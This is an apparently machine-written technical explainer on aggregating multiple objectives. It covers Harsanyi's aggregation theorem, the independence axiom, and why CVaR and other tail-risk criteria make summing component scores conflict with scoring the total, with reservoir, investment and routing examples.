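# Combining Objectives That Do Not Follow Expected Utility

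## When is adding objectives together justified?

Many choices must serve several objectives. A reservoir operator wants to store water for farms but also leave room for floods, and a delivery firm wants its vans to be both fast and safe. The usual way to combine objectives into one ranking is a weighted sum. This method multiplies an option's rating on each objective by a weight that reflects how much that objective matters, adds the results, and ranks the options from highest total to lowest.

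Ratings can be added, but they can also be multiplied, or the lowest can be used, or one objective can be turned into a limit within which the others are maximised. The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. For choices with uncertain results, he assumed, roughly, that every objective and the combined ranking follow expected utility, and that the combined ranking matches the objectives whenever they all agree. It follows that the combined ranking is given by a weighted sum of the objectives. But Harsanyi's first assumption fails for many objectives in practical use, such as those based on the worst outcomes or on reaching a set level.

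Harsanyi and most of the economists who took up his theorem wrote about welfare. In their papers, "individuals" have preferences and "society" has a ranking that combines them. The mathematics does not depend on that interpretation. Here, an individual's preferences are a component objective, society's preferences are the overall objective, and "prefers" means only "ranks higher".

### Lotteries and expected utility

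A state is one complete way the uncertainty could turn out, such as a wet winter followed by a dry summer. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. Suppose lottery A pays 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while lottery B pays 7 for certain. The average payoff of A is 8, so an objective that ranks lotteries only by average payoff puts A above B.

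Expected utility is more general than ranking by average payoff. It assigns a utility to each outcome and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those utilities. If the utility of a payoff is the payoff itself, this is the same as ranking by average payoff. If it is the square root of the payoff, A scores 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53 and B scores 2.65, so B ranks higher. This is risk aversion. The square root flattens as payoffs rise, so going from 7 to 10 adds less utility than an equal increase from a lower payoff. An objective can therefore be risk-averse and still satisfy Harsanyi's assumption.

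John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which rankings of lotteries have this form. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the requirements as four axioms. Completeness means that any two lotteries can be compared, and transitivity that the comparisons never run in a circle. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability, however tiny, could make up for them. The fourth, the independence axiom, matters most for everything that follows:

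If A is better than B, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps A better.

In the square-root example, B beats A. Suppose a fair coin is tossed first, and the chosen lottery goes ahead on heads while tails pays 0. The mixed version of B pays 7 with probability 0.5, and the mixed version of A pays 10 with probability 0.4. Their scores are 1.32 and 1.26, so B still beats A. The gap is exactly half what it was, because tails contributes the same amount to both scores.

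Behind this sits a simple equation. For an expected-utility preference, the utility of a mixture is the mixture of the utilities:

U(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q)

where λp + (1 − λ)q stands for playing lottery p with probability λ and lottery q otherwise. A function with this property respects mixing. The utility scale is otherwise fairly loose: one can move its zero and stretch its unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the ranking stays the same.

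### The theorem

Harsanyi connected the components to the overall objective with a version of the Pareto principle. Each component's own criterion gives every lottery a score, which for an expected-utility component is the expected utility. Ex ante Pareto requires that if one lottery scores higher than another on every component, the overall objective also ranks it higher. "Ex ante" means that the comparison takes place before the uncertainty resolves, so the scores apply to whole lotteries rather than to the outcomes later drawn from them.

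Writers on the theorem use several versions of this requirement. Harsanyi's 1955 version says that if every component is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall objective is too. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on the goals of AI systems, derives this from the version about strict preference and the mild assumption that every component prefers some option C to some option D. If all components are indifferent between A and B, then mixing a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B makes every component prefer the first mixture. The overall objective must therefore prefer it as well. As the chance shrinks towards zero, continuity implies that the overall objective cannot rank B above A. Swapping C and D in the argument shows that it cannot rank A above B either, so it must be indifferent.

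The theorem itself is short. In the form that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give it, suppose that the components and the overall objective all have expected-utility preferences over the same lotteries, and that the tie version of ex ante Pareto holds. Then, whichever utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ and W one picks to represent them, there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that for every lottery p

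W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

If the overall objective only has to preserve ties shared by all components, the weights may have any sign. For example, an overall objective that reverses its only component's ranking still preserves that component's ties, but gives it a negative weight. Adding Strong Pareto gives positive weights. This condition requires the overall objective to rank p above q whenever no component ranks p below q and at least one ranks p above q.

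### Why the sum follows

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the two-component case with fruit and coin tosses, and their argument also applies to the reservoir. Let water supply and flood protection each have a utility scale from 0 to 1, and write an outcome as a pair, supply first. Set the overall utility of (0, 0) at 0 and of (1, 1) at 1. Suppose the overall utility of (1, 0), perfect supply with no protection, is 0.7, and that of (0, 1) is 0.3. What overall utility must (0.6, 0.5) have?

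One coin toss yields utilities of (0.6, 0.5) for supply and protection on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Another yields (0.6, 0) on heads and (0, 0.5) on tails. Both tosses give supply an expected utility of 0.3 and protection 0.25, so by ex ante Pareto the overall objective must be indifferent between them. Since the overall objective is also an expected utility, and (0, 0) has an overall utility of 0, the overall utility of (0.6, 0.5) must equal that of (0.6, 0) plus that of (0, 0.5).

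It remains to find those two. From the standpoint of supply, a certain 0.6 is exactly as good as a 60% chance of 1, while protection sits at 0 either way. Ex ante Pareto again makes the overall objective indifferent, so (0.6, 0) is worth 60% of 0.7, which is 0.42. In the same way (0, 0.5) is worth half of 0.3, or 0.15. The total is 0.57, a weighted sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3. (The weights had to add up to 1; running the coin tosses with (1, 1) in place of (0.6, 0.5) shows why.)

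That comparison of coin tosses contains most of the theorem's content. In one toss, the two objectives do well or badly together, while in the other, exactly one does well. An overall objective that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions must treat the two tosses as equally good, so it cannot depend on how the components' successes and failures line up.

The general proof uses the same ideas. It represents each lottery p as a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are the lottery's component utilities, (U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)).

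1. Any two lotteries can be mixed, and each Uᵢ respects mixing, so if two points are reachable then so is every point on the straight line between them. The reachable points form a convex set.
2. If two lotteries land on the same point, every component is indifferent between them, and by ex ante Pareto so is the overall objective. The overall utility therefore depends on the point alone: W(p) = F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)) for some function F.
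3. W respects mixing as well. So the value of F at a point part of the way between two others is the corresponding average of its values there.
4. A function that behaves like this on a convex set is affine, that is, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, builds his proofs on this fact from linear algebra.

Until step 3, F could have been almost anything.

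The coin-toss proof needs outcomes such as (0.6, 0), where one component keeps its result and the other drops to the bottom of its scale. Real objectives cannot always be varied independently like this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's 1955 proof tacitly assumed they could, and that he made the assumption explicit only in 1992. The convexity proof does not need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that the weights are unique exactly when no component's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. For example, if a third component is the sum of two others, then U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and 3U₁ + 3U₂ − U₃ are the same function, so a negative weight on the third component does not show that the overall objective decreases as that component increases.

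### Where expected utility enters

The proof assumes that the components follow expected utility (step 1) and that the overall objective does too (step 3). The conclusion can fail if either assumption is false.

The overall objective can violate expected utility even when its components follow it. For example, it could rank lotteries by the product of the two components' expected scores. As long as the scores are positive, this satisfies ex ante Pareto, since raising both scores raises the product. But the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get 0, while a fair coin toss between them gives each component an expected score of 0.5 and so gets 0.25. The objective therefore prefers the coin toss to either outcome, which the independence axiom forbids. It is debatable whether this is a defect. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that society might reasonably prefer the coin toss because it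 gives each person a fair chance. Someone who agrees with Diamond can take the theorem as a good reason to doubt its premise that the overall objective follows expected utility.

Harsanyi's argument for adding objectives depends on each component following expected utility. An online essay, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, traces the theorem to one comparison. Each individual is indifferent between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0, so by ex ante Pareto the group must be indifferent too. But a component that considers only the worst case gives the sure 1 a score of 1 and the gamble a score of 0. Since that component is not indifferent, ex ante Pareto no longer requires the group to be.

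The same point can be put as a fact about arithmetic. With expected utility there are two operations to perform, averaging over states and adding over components, and they can go in either order. Here is one way of running the reservoir in two equally likely years, with equal weights and with utilities on a scale of 0 to 10:

| | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
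| Flood protection | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Sum of the two | 12 | 13 | 12.5 | 12 |

Adding the scores means applying each component's risk criterion and then summing the results. Scoring the total means summing the components' outcomes in each state and then applying one risk criterion to the total. If the criterion is the average, adding the scores gives 7 + 5.5 = 12.5, and scoring the total also gives 12.5. If it is the worst case, adding the scores gives 4 + 2 = 6, while scoring the total gives 12. The results differ because the worst year for supply is the best year for protection, so adding the scores counts both bad years although only one can happen.

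The natural consistency principle for adding the scores is ex ante Pareto. For scoring the total, it is statewise dominance, which requires the overall objective to prefer one option to another if it ranks the first option's result higher in every state. Statewise dominance is about as weak as a requirement on choice under uncertainty can be, since violating it means picking an option while knowing that the other would turn out better in every state. A weighted sum of expected utilities satisfies both principles. If every component's average goes up, so does the weighted sum of the averages (given positive weights), and if the weighted total goes up in every state, so does its average.

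All of this assumes that the components agree on the probabilities. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato 2018) drops that assumption by replacing von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework with Leonard Savage's, in which each individual's probabilities are part of that individual's preferences and can differ from anyone else's. With two components and two states, the overall expected utility is a sum of two terms, one per state, while the sum of the components' expected utilities has four, one per component and state. The four terms can be reduced to two for every possible option if the components share either their probabilities or their utilities. If they differ in both, and rank at least one pair of options alike, no overall expected-utility preference satisfies ex ante Pareto. This is a serious obstacle for a society whose members disagree about the facts, but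 probably a smaller one for the component objectives of a single system, which can usually draw on one forecast.

### Weights and scales

Harsanyi's theorem establishes that weights exist but does not give their values. It could hardly do so, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of the utility it multiplies.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives an example of the difficulty. Two equally large groups choose between a and b, and b has utility 0 for everyone. In the first group, a has utility 1 for 90% of people and −1 for the rest, an average of 0.8. In the second, a has utility 1 for 30% and −1 for 70%, an average of −0.4. The averages sum to 0.4, so a wins. Tripling every utility in the second group changes nobody's choices, whether among sure outcomes or lotteries, but it lowers that group's average to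 −1.2 and the sum to −0.4, so b wins. Choices cannot show which scale is right, so whoever adds the utilities has to decide.

For people, there is a natural way to set the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, and this makes the weights equal. No similar principle is available for water supply and flood protection, because they have no common level to swap. Mongin's result is weaker but applies more widely. He asks for a single rule that works for every possible list of component utility functions, and requires that its ranking of two lotteries depend only on the components' utilities for those two. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this implies that the weights stay the same, up to a common factor, whatever the utility functions are, though they can still be any numbers.

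A second problem with the scales is that the theorem uses utilities whose averages reproduce a component's ranking of lotteries, and these need not be the numbers in which people ordinarily record the objective. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome that gives two people 5 each with one that gives 10 to one person and 0 to the other. The raw numbers sum to 10 in both cases. If both people are risk-averse with square-root utilities, the sums that the theorem justifies are 4.47 for the equal outcome and 3.16 for the unequal one, so the equal outcome is better. A component's attitude to risk therefore partly determines how it trades off against the others, and Harsanyi's theorem does not in general justify adding raw measurements. His long dispute with Amartya Sen concerned a similar problem. Harsanyi took the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, while Sen held that numbers which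 only encode choices among lotteries need not measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin try to meet this objection by starting from an independently defined utilitarian sum.

### Criteria outside the assumption

The theorem entered discussions of AI through the question of how a machine should combine many people's wishes. A clear example is the essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay's first axiom is that "Every person, and the FAI, are VNM-rational agents", where FAI means "friendly AI" and VNM means von Neumann and Morgenstern. The essay advises people who dislike adding utilities to learn to like it, since any other rule can lead the AI to an option that everyone thinks is worse than some alternative.

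Readers who replied objected to the axiom. One remarked that humans are not VNM-rational. The author answered that only VNM-rational agents have coherent preferences, and a reader replied that agents who satisfy just some of the axioms have coherent preferences too and "they just don't mix well with probabilities". Another reader imagined two agents, one wanting a universe of paperclips and the other a universe of staples, each with a 30% chance of winning a fight for it. An AI that leaves neither agent worse off has to prefer an even lottery between the two universes to the certainty of either, as in Diamond's coin toss. These replies seem right about the logic. The essay's warning holds for an overall objective that already follows expected utility, but it gives no independent reason why the objective should.

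Several commonly used criteria do not fit the axiom. The table applies five of them, with the plain average for comparison, to a lottery that pays 0 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.7. Utility equals payoff throughout.

| Criterion | Rule | Result for this lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Probability-weighted average | 8 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), α = 0.2 | Average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases | 2.5 |
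| Worst-case criterion | Worst possible outcome | 0 |
| Multiple-prior preference | Lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions | 7, if the chance of 0 may be 0.2 and the chance of 10 only 0.6 |
| Rank-dependent preference | Average in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank from worst to best | 5.7, with the square-root weighting described below |
| Satisficing constraint | Reach a set level; no credit for exceeding it | Met, if the level is an average of 7 |

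For CVaR, the worst fifth of cases consists of the 10% that pay 0 and another 10% taken from those that pay 5, so the CVaR is their average, 2.5. At α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. (For losses, the worst cases are the largest losses, and a lower CVaR is better.) CVaR violates the independence axiom, and so does the worst-case criterion. Under the worst-case criterion, a sure 10 beats a sure 5, but if each is mixed with a small chance of 0, both have a worst case of 0 and are ranked equally.

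Multiple-prior preferences are for situations in which nobody knows the probabilities exactly. Mongin and Pivato note that decision theorists represent such beliefs by sets of probability distributions, and that economists call the subject "ambiguity" to distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a state has a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and each bet is scored by its lowest expected payoff. A bet that pays 10 if the state occurs scores 4, and so does the opposite bet. If a fair coin decides which bet to take, the chance of winning 10 is one half whether or not the state occurs, so the mixture scores 5, whereas under expected utility a mixture of two lotteries each worth 4 is also worth 4.

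With a rank-dependent preference, we rank the outcomes from worst to best and apply a curve that rises from 0 to 1 to the running total of their probabilities. Each outcome's weight is the amount the curve rises when its probability is added to the total. In the table's lottery, the running totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their square roots are 0.32, 0.55 and 1, so the weights are 0.32 for the payoff of 0, 0.23 for 5 and 0.45 for 10. The worst outcome's weight is more than three times its probability. Replacing the square root with a straight line gives expected utility, and a curve that rises linearly to 1 at α and then stays flat gives CVaR. CVaR is also a multiple-prior criterion, for the set of distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α, so these families overlap considerably.

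Some satisficing constraints are compatible with expected utility. If every payoff of at least 5 has a utility of 1 and every lower payoff has a utility of 0, the expected utility is the probability of getting at least 5, which is 0.9 here. A threshold on the score of the whole lottery, such as "the average must be at least 7", is not compatible. A lottery with an average of 9 passes and one with an average of 3 fails. If each is mixed half and half with a lottery whose average is 1, the averages become 5 and 2, so both fail and the constraint no longer distinguishes between them.

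## What breaks when the objectives are averse to tail risk?

Designers use CVaR when a good average could hide an occasional disaster. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) mentions the task of finding the shortest path to an organ for surgery, where some short paths run dangerously close to an artery. A system with one such objective can simply maximise its CVaR, but problems arise when there are two.

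### One example, two answers

Suppose there are two equally likely states and two component objectives, each scored by its CVaR at α = 0.5, the average over its worst half of cases. Here the worst half is the worse state, so the CVaR equals the worst case. Option X gives the components (1, 0) in state 1 and (0, 1) in state 2. Option Y gives them (0.4, 0.4) in both states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Each component's CVaR | Adding the scores | Scoring the total |
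|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Y ranks first, by 0.8 to 0, if we add the scores, but X ranks first, by 1 to 0.8, if we score the total. X's total is 1 in either state, so it carries no risk.

Scoring the total breaks ex ante Pareto. Both components score Y higher, and the overall objective chooses X anyway.

Adding the scores violates statewise dominance, even when the rule's own ranking of certain outcomes determines which outcome is better in each state. The CVaR of a certain outcome is that outcome, so the rule values a certain (1, 0) at 1 and a certain (0.4, 0.4) at 0.8. Someone who follows the rule therefore picks Y while knowing that, in either state, X will give the outcome the rule ranks higher.

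With expected value instead of CVaR, there is no conflict. Each component gets 0.5 from X and 0.4 from Y, and the sums are 1 and 0.8, so X ranks first for each component and for the sum.

The conflict does not depend on a careful choice of numbers. For α above 0.5, each component's CVaR for X is 1 − 1/(2α), which stays below Y's 0.4 until α reaches 5/6. From there, the conflict returns if Y gives each component slightly more. At α = 0.9, for example, X scores 0.444 on each component, so a Y that gives each of them 0.47 for certain is enough. Such a Y exists for every α below 1, because X's score on each component is then always less than 0.5. The loss can also be large. At α = 0.5, adding the scores would still choose Y if it gave each component only 0.01, which means giving up a certain total of 1 for a certain total of 0.02.

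Nor do unequal weights help. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, give nearly the same example with weights λ and 1 − λ on two components that consider only the worst case. The weighted sum of the scores for their version of X is 0. If the overall objective has a multiple-prior preference of its own, however, it must value that option at no less than the smaller of λ and 1 − λ. The two values agree only if one of the weights is zero, in which case there is nothing left to combine. (Their theorem extends the impossibility to a wide class of preferences.)

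### Where the two sums part company

The reason is CVaR's multiple-prior form, in which any probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/α. Godbout and Durand call this limit a "perturbation budget". At α = 0.5 the budget is 2, enough to move all the probability onto either of the two states.

For X, the first component's score puts all the probability on state 2, and the second component's score puts it all on state 1. Adding the scores therefore combines two sets of probabilities that cannot both be right. Scoring the total requires using one set for both components, and X's total is 1 whichever set is used.

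It follows that the score of a total payoff is never lower than the sum of the separate scores. For losses the inequality is reversed, which finance textbooks call subadditivity. An example in *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) has two investments, each with a CVaR of 800 over the worst 5% of cases. These scores add up to 1600, but the CVaR of the combined loss is only 1000. This happens if each investment loses 1000 with probability 0.04 and the two never fail together. Each investment then loses 1000 in four-fifths of its worst 5% of cases, which averages to 800. The combined position has an 8% chance of losing 1000, so it loses 1000 in all of its worst 5% of cases, but never more.

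An investor is right to count this as a benefit, because money gained on one holding makes up for money lost on the other. It is much less obvious that better water supply makes up for worse flood protection, or the reverse. Scoring the total assumes that the two objectives compensate for each other in every state, at the rate the weights set. It also ignores any risk attitude specified for each objective separately, such as CVaR chosen because each objective has its own tail risk to limit.

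Adding the scores is a poor way to guard against lopsided outcomes. If such outcomes are bad, they should also be bad when they are certain, yet the rule ranks a certain (1, 0) above a certain (0.4, 0.4). The reasonable concern that X always leaves one component with nothing might therefore favor Y, but it is a poor defense of the rule.

Gajdos and colleagues show that adding the scores preserves ex ante Pareto but gives up a weak form of the sure-thing principle. This principle says roughly that if one result in state 1 is better than another, with state 2 held fixed, then changing what happens in state 2 should not reverse the order. Suppose state 2 brings (0, 1). Getting (1, 0) in state 1 then gives a sum of scores of 0, and getting (0.4, 0.4) gives 0.4, so (0.4, 0.4) is better. Now suppose state 2 brings (1, 0) instead. The sums become 1 and 0.4, so (1, 0) is better. Which result is better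 in state 1 therefore depends on what would have happened in state 2, even when state 2 does not occur.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, has a related distinction. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to handle several rewards. "Expected scalarized return" combines the rewards within each outcome and then averages across outcomes, whereas "scalarized expected return" averages each reward across outcomes and then combines the averages. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, but it can with other formulas. If the formula takes the lower of the two rewards, X scores 0 and Y scores 0.4 when combining comes first, while X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.4 when averaging comes first. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) likewise notes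 that applying a nonlinear utility before or after averaging can change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, ranks higher.

The choice can enter a system even when no one adds the objectives together. *MORSE* (2025), a method for managing supply chains, estimates each policy's CVaR separately for each objective from 500 simulated episodes, and searches for policies that no other policy beats on every objective. Such a search would discard X, which scores (0, 0) against Y's (0.4, 0.4), so anyone who later wanted to compare the totals would never see X.

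### How CVaR violates independence

Harsanyi's theorem rules out this conflict for expected-utility components, so CVaR must violate one of the expected-utility axioms. It violates independence, and a single component is enough to show it. Keep α = 0.5 and compare two lotteries:

- A pays 0.4 for certain. Its CVaR is 0.4.
- B pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. Its worst half is one part 0 and one part 1, so its CVaR is 0.5.

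B ranks higher. Now suppose each lottery is replaced by a payoff of 0 with probability 1/4. The new version of A pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 0.4 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.2. The new version of B pays 0 with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. The payoff of 1 makes up the remaining 1/16 of probability in its worst half, so its CVaR is (1/16)/(1/2) = 0.125. A now ranks higher, even though both lotteries changed in the same way.

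Under expected value, mixing in the 0 would have multiplied both scores by 3/4. CVaR instead halves A's score and cuts B's to a quarter of what it was. The added zeros fill part of the tail that CVaR averages, and in B's case they replace most of the payoffs of 1 that had raised its score.

*Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (Cominetti and Torrico, 2013) illustrates the independence axiom with a driver who prefers one of two roads on the far side of a bridge. If the bridge is closed, the driver must take the same long detour either way, so the chance of closure seems to be no reason to prefer the other road.

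People do violate the axiom, as the economist Maurice Allais observed, and Cominetti and Torrico restate his result as travel times. Most people prefer a certain time of 50 to one of 35 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2. If there is also a 75% chance of a detour that takes 100 whichever option they picked, they tend to switch to the risky one. This doesn't support criteria such as CVaR, which reverses in the opposite direction, from B to A. Algebra shows that on pairs of this shape CVaR can never produce Allais's pattern. Cominetti and Torrico also suspect that the inconsistency might disappear if people saw the choice as it occurs on the road, where the driver can wait to find out whether the bridge is open.

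### Averaging outcomes and tossing coins

De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2015), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, distinguish two ways to combine a pair of lotteries half and half. An investor can hold half of each, which averages the payoffs within every state, or toss a coin and hold only one, which mixes the probabilities. Much of the confusion about risk aversion comes from conflating the two. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) points out that the coin toss produces a different random payoff from holding half of each.

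Averaging the payoffs of two bets within each state can raise CVaR even when randomising between the bets does not. For example, with two equally likely states, one bet might pay 1 only in state 1 and another only in state 2. Each has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5. Half of each bet pays 0.5 in both states, so its CVaR is 0.5. A fair coin toss between the bets still pays 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0.

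Randomising can also lower the score. A certain 1 and a certain 0 have an average score of 0.5, but an even coin toss between them scores 0. A proof in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that the same thing can happen with two lotteries that CVaR ranks equally. To put numbers into its formula, suppose one lottery has a loss of 0 with probability 1/2 and losses of 1 or 5 with probability 1/4 each, and the other has a loss of 2 or 3 with equal probability. Over the worst half of cases, each lottery has an average loss of 3, but an even mixture of the two has an average loss of 3.25. An expected-utility component that was indifferent between the two lotteries would also be indifferent between either of them and the mixture.

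In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) state the general rule that CVaR of losses, which they call average value at risk, is convex in outcomes and concave in probabilities. Averaging two losses state by state therefore never gives a worse score than the average of their scores, and randomising between them never gives a better score than that average. Shapiro and Li note that concavity in probabilities helps to prove that a risk-averse decision-maker does not need randomised policies.

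CVaR is also a multiple-prior criterion, but it treats a coin toss differently from the preference in the earlier example of two bets on a state of unknown probability, which is why the results differ. In that example, the multiple-prior preference favoured a coin toss, but the coin's odds were fixed and only the state's probability was uncertain. CVaR treats the coin as another source of risk and can reweight its bad side like any other bad event.

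If we think of the state as a coin toss, option X is an even mixture of a certain (1, 0) and a certain (0, 1). Harsanyi's proof plots each lottery by its component scores and relies on a mixture landing on the straight line between the lotteries it mixes. Expected-value components would put X at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), but CVaR components put it at (0, 0), which is off that line. The total is 1 whichever way the coin lands, so X carries no risk under an overall objective that scores the total.

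### A criterion that only looks non-standard

It would be a mistake to conclude that any unfamiliar risk formula causes this conflict. Entropic risk gives a lottery x the score

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θx)]

where E is the expected value and θ > 0 sets the degree of caution. As θ approaches 0 the score approaches the average, and as θ grows it approaches the worst case, so entropic risk covers the same range as CVaR. With a logarithm outside the expectation, it does not look like expected utility either.

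But the entropic score ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does when the utility function is u(x) = −exp(−θx), which rises with x and flattens out. The score is an increasing function of the expected value of u, so a lottery with a higher expected utility always has a higher score. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) derives the formula as a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount with the same expected utility as the lottery. The logarithm only converts utility back into the original units.

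Here are X and Y again, with θ = 1:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each component's entropic score | 0.380 | 0.4 |
| Adding the scores | 0.760 | 0.8 |
| Scoring the total | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the exponential utilities, in either state | −1.368 | −1.341 |

At θ = 1, each component prefers Y, as with CVaR. If we add the exponential utilities within each state, Y also has the higher sum in both states, so ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance no longer conflict. The two principles also agree at θ = 0.5, but on X. Each component prefers X, scoring it at 0.438, and X's utilities have the higher sum in both states.

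The middle rows of the table show how easy it is to lose this advantage. Adding the entropic scores still violates statewise dominance, because a certain (1, 0) scores 1 and a certain (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.8, just as before. Scoring the total still overrides both components. Harsanyi's theorem instead supports summing the utilities, but that sum ranks a certain (0.4, 0.4) above a certain (1, 0), so a designer who insists on ranking sure outcomes by their raw total cannot use it.

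Entropic risk also keeps the same ranking of two options when the same independent random quantity is added to both. Cominetti and Torrico illustrate this advantage with a choice of routes. Suppose a driver scores each route by its mean time plus one standard deviation and prefers the lower score. The first route has a mean of 11 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5. They score 12 and 12.24, so the driver prefers the first. Now suppose both routes continue along a shared last leg with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, independent of everything before it. The scores become 22.73 and 22.65, so the driver prefers the second. For normally distributed times, CVaR is also the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation, so it can reverse in the same way. If the overall objective is the CVaR of a total, a component that the choice does not affect can therefore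 determine which option is chosen. Cominetti and Torrico, extending earlier results, prove that among expected-utility and rank-dependent criteria, only entropic risk (with the plain average as its limiting case) avoids this.

### Why no relabelling rescues CVaR

A change of utility scale can turn the entropic formula into expected utility, but no such change can do the same for CVaR. At α = 0.5, an even chance of 0 or 1 has a CVaR of 0, the same as a certain 0. A utility function u that reproduced CVaR's ranking would therefore have to satisfy ½u(0) + ½u(1) = u(0), which implies u(1) = u(0). This contradicts the fact that CVaR ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0.

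The A and B lotteries lead to the same conclusion. Replacing each lottery by 0 with probability 1/4 multiplies both expected utilities by 3/4 and adds the same constant to each, so it cannot reverse their order, whatever utilities we assign to the payoffs. More generally, *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) lists the properties that make a criterion the certainty equivalent of some utility. One of them, quasi-linearity, is a form of the independence axiom, and CVaR lacks it.

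The result also follows from Cominetti and Torrico's theorem about fixed additions. Adding a sure amount to a lottery raises its CVaR by that amount, and the only certainty equivalents with this property are the entropic ones and the plain average. Doubling every payoff doubles the CVaR but not an entropic score. At θ = 1, for example, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.380, while an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 0.566. So CVaR matches one of these certainty equivalents only at α = 1, where it is the average.

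CVaR does come tantalisingly close. Shapiro and Li give a standard formula for losses which, turned round for payoffs, makes CVaR the largest value of

τ − (1/α) E[max(0, τ − x)]

over all numbers τ. For any fixed τ this is an expected utility. Its utility function rises steeply up to τ and is flat above it. The table applies the formula to A and B at the two values of τ that matter.

| | A | B | A with 0 mixed in | B with 0 mixed in |
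|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| τ = 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.125 |
| CVaR (the larger of the two) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 |

With τ fixed at 0.4, A beats B before and after the mixing, and with τ fixed at 1, B beats A both times. The ranking reverses only in the bottom row, because CVaR uses τ = 0.4 for both versions of A and τ = 1 for both versions of B. In effect, the utility function depends on the lottery, so no single relabelling of outcomes works for all lotteries.

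The same obstacle limits what a designer can do by adjusting rewards. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* reports a result by Skalse and Abate that most multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks cannot be expressed with the usual kind of reward, a single number that depends only on the current step.

If a designer fixes τ in advance, the component follows expected utility but no longer ranks options by CVaR. In the original example, fixing τ at 0.4 makes both components rank Y above X, and Y also has the higher total utility in each state. Fixing τ at 1 makes both components rank X above Y, and so does their total utility.

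## How does correlation between objectives affect the result?

A designer can add the objectives' separate scores knowing only each objective's own distribution, but scoring the total also requires knowing how often the objectives do badly in the same state. Option X beat option Y on the total because X's two components never did badly together, which does not affect either component's own CVaR.

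### Two rare losses

If we scale down the two investments from the earlier example so that each loses 100 with probability 4%, each has a CVaR of 80 over the worst 5% of cases. The scores add up to 160, and lower is better because they measure losses.

The CVaR of the total loss depends on how often the losses coincide. If they always coincide, the total is 200 with probability 4%, and its CVaR is 160. If they are independent, both occur with probability 0.16% and exactly one occurs with probability 7.68%. The worst 5% of cases consists of 0.16% with a total of 200 and 4.84% with a total of 100, so the average over those cases, which is the CVaR, is 103.2. If the losses never coincide, the CVaR is 100.

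The cases in between depend on the probability q that both losses occur. The CVaR of the total is 100 + 2000q for q up to 3%, and 160 for any larger q.

| Probability that both losses occur | Correlation | Adding the scores | Scoring the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | −0.04 | 160 | 100 |
| 0.16% (independent) | 0 | 160 | 103.2 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 160 | 120 |
| 2% | 0.48 | 160 | 140 |
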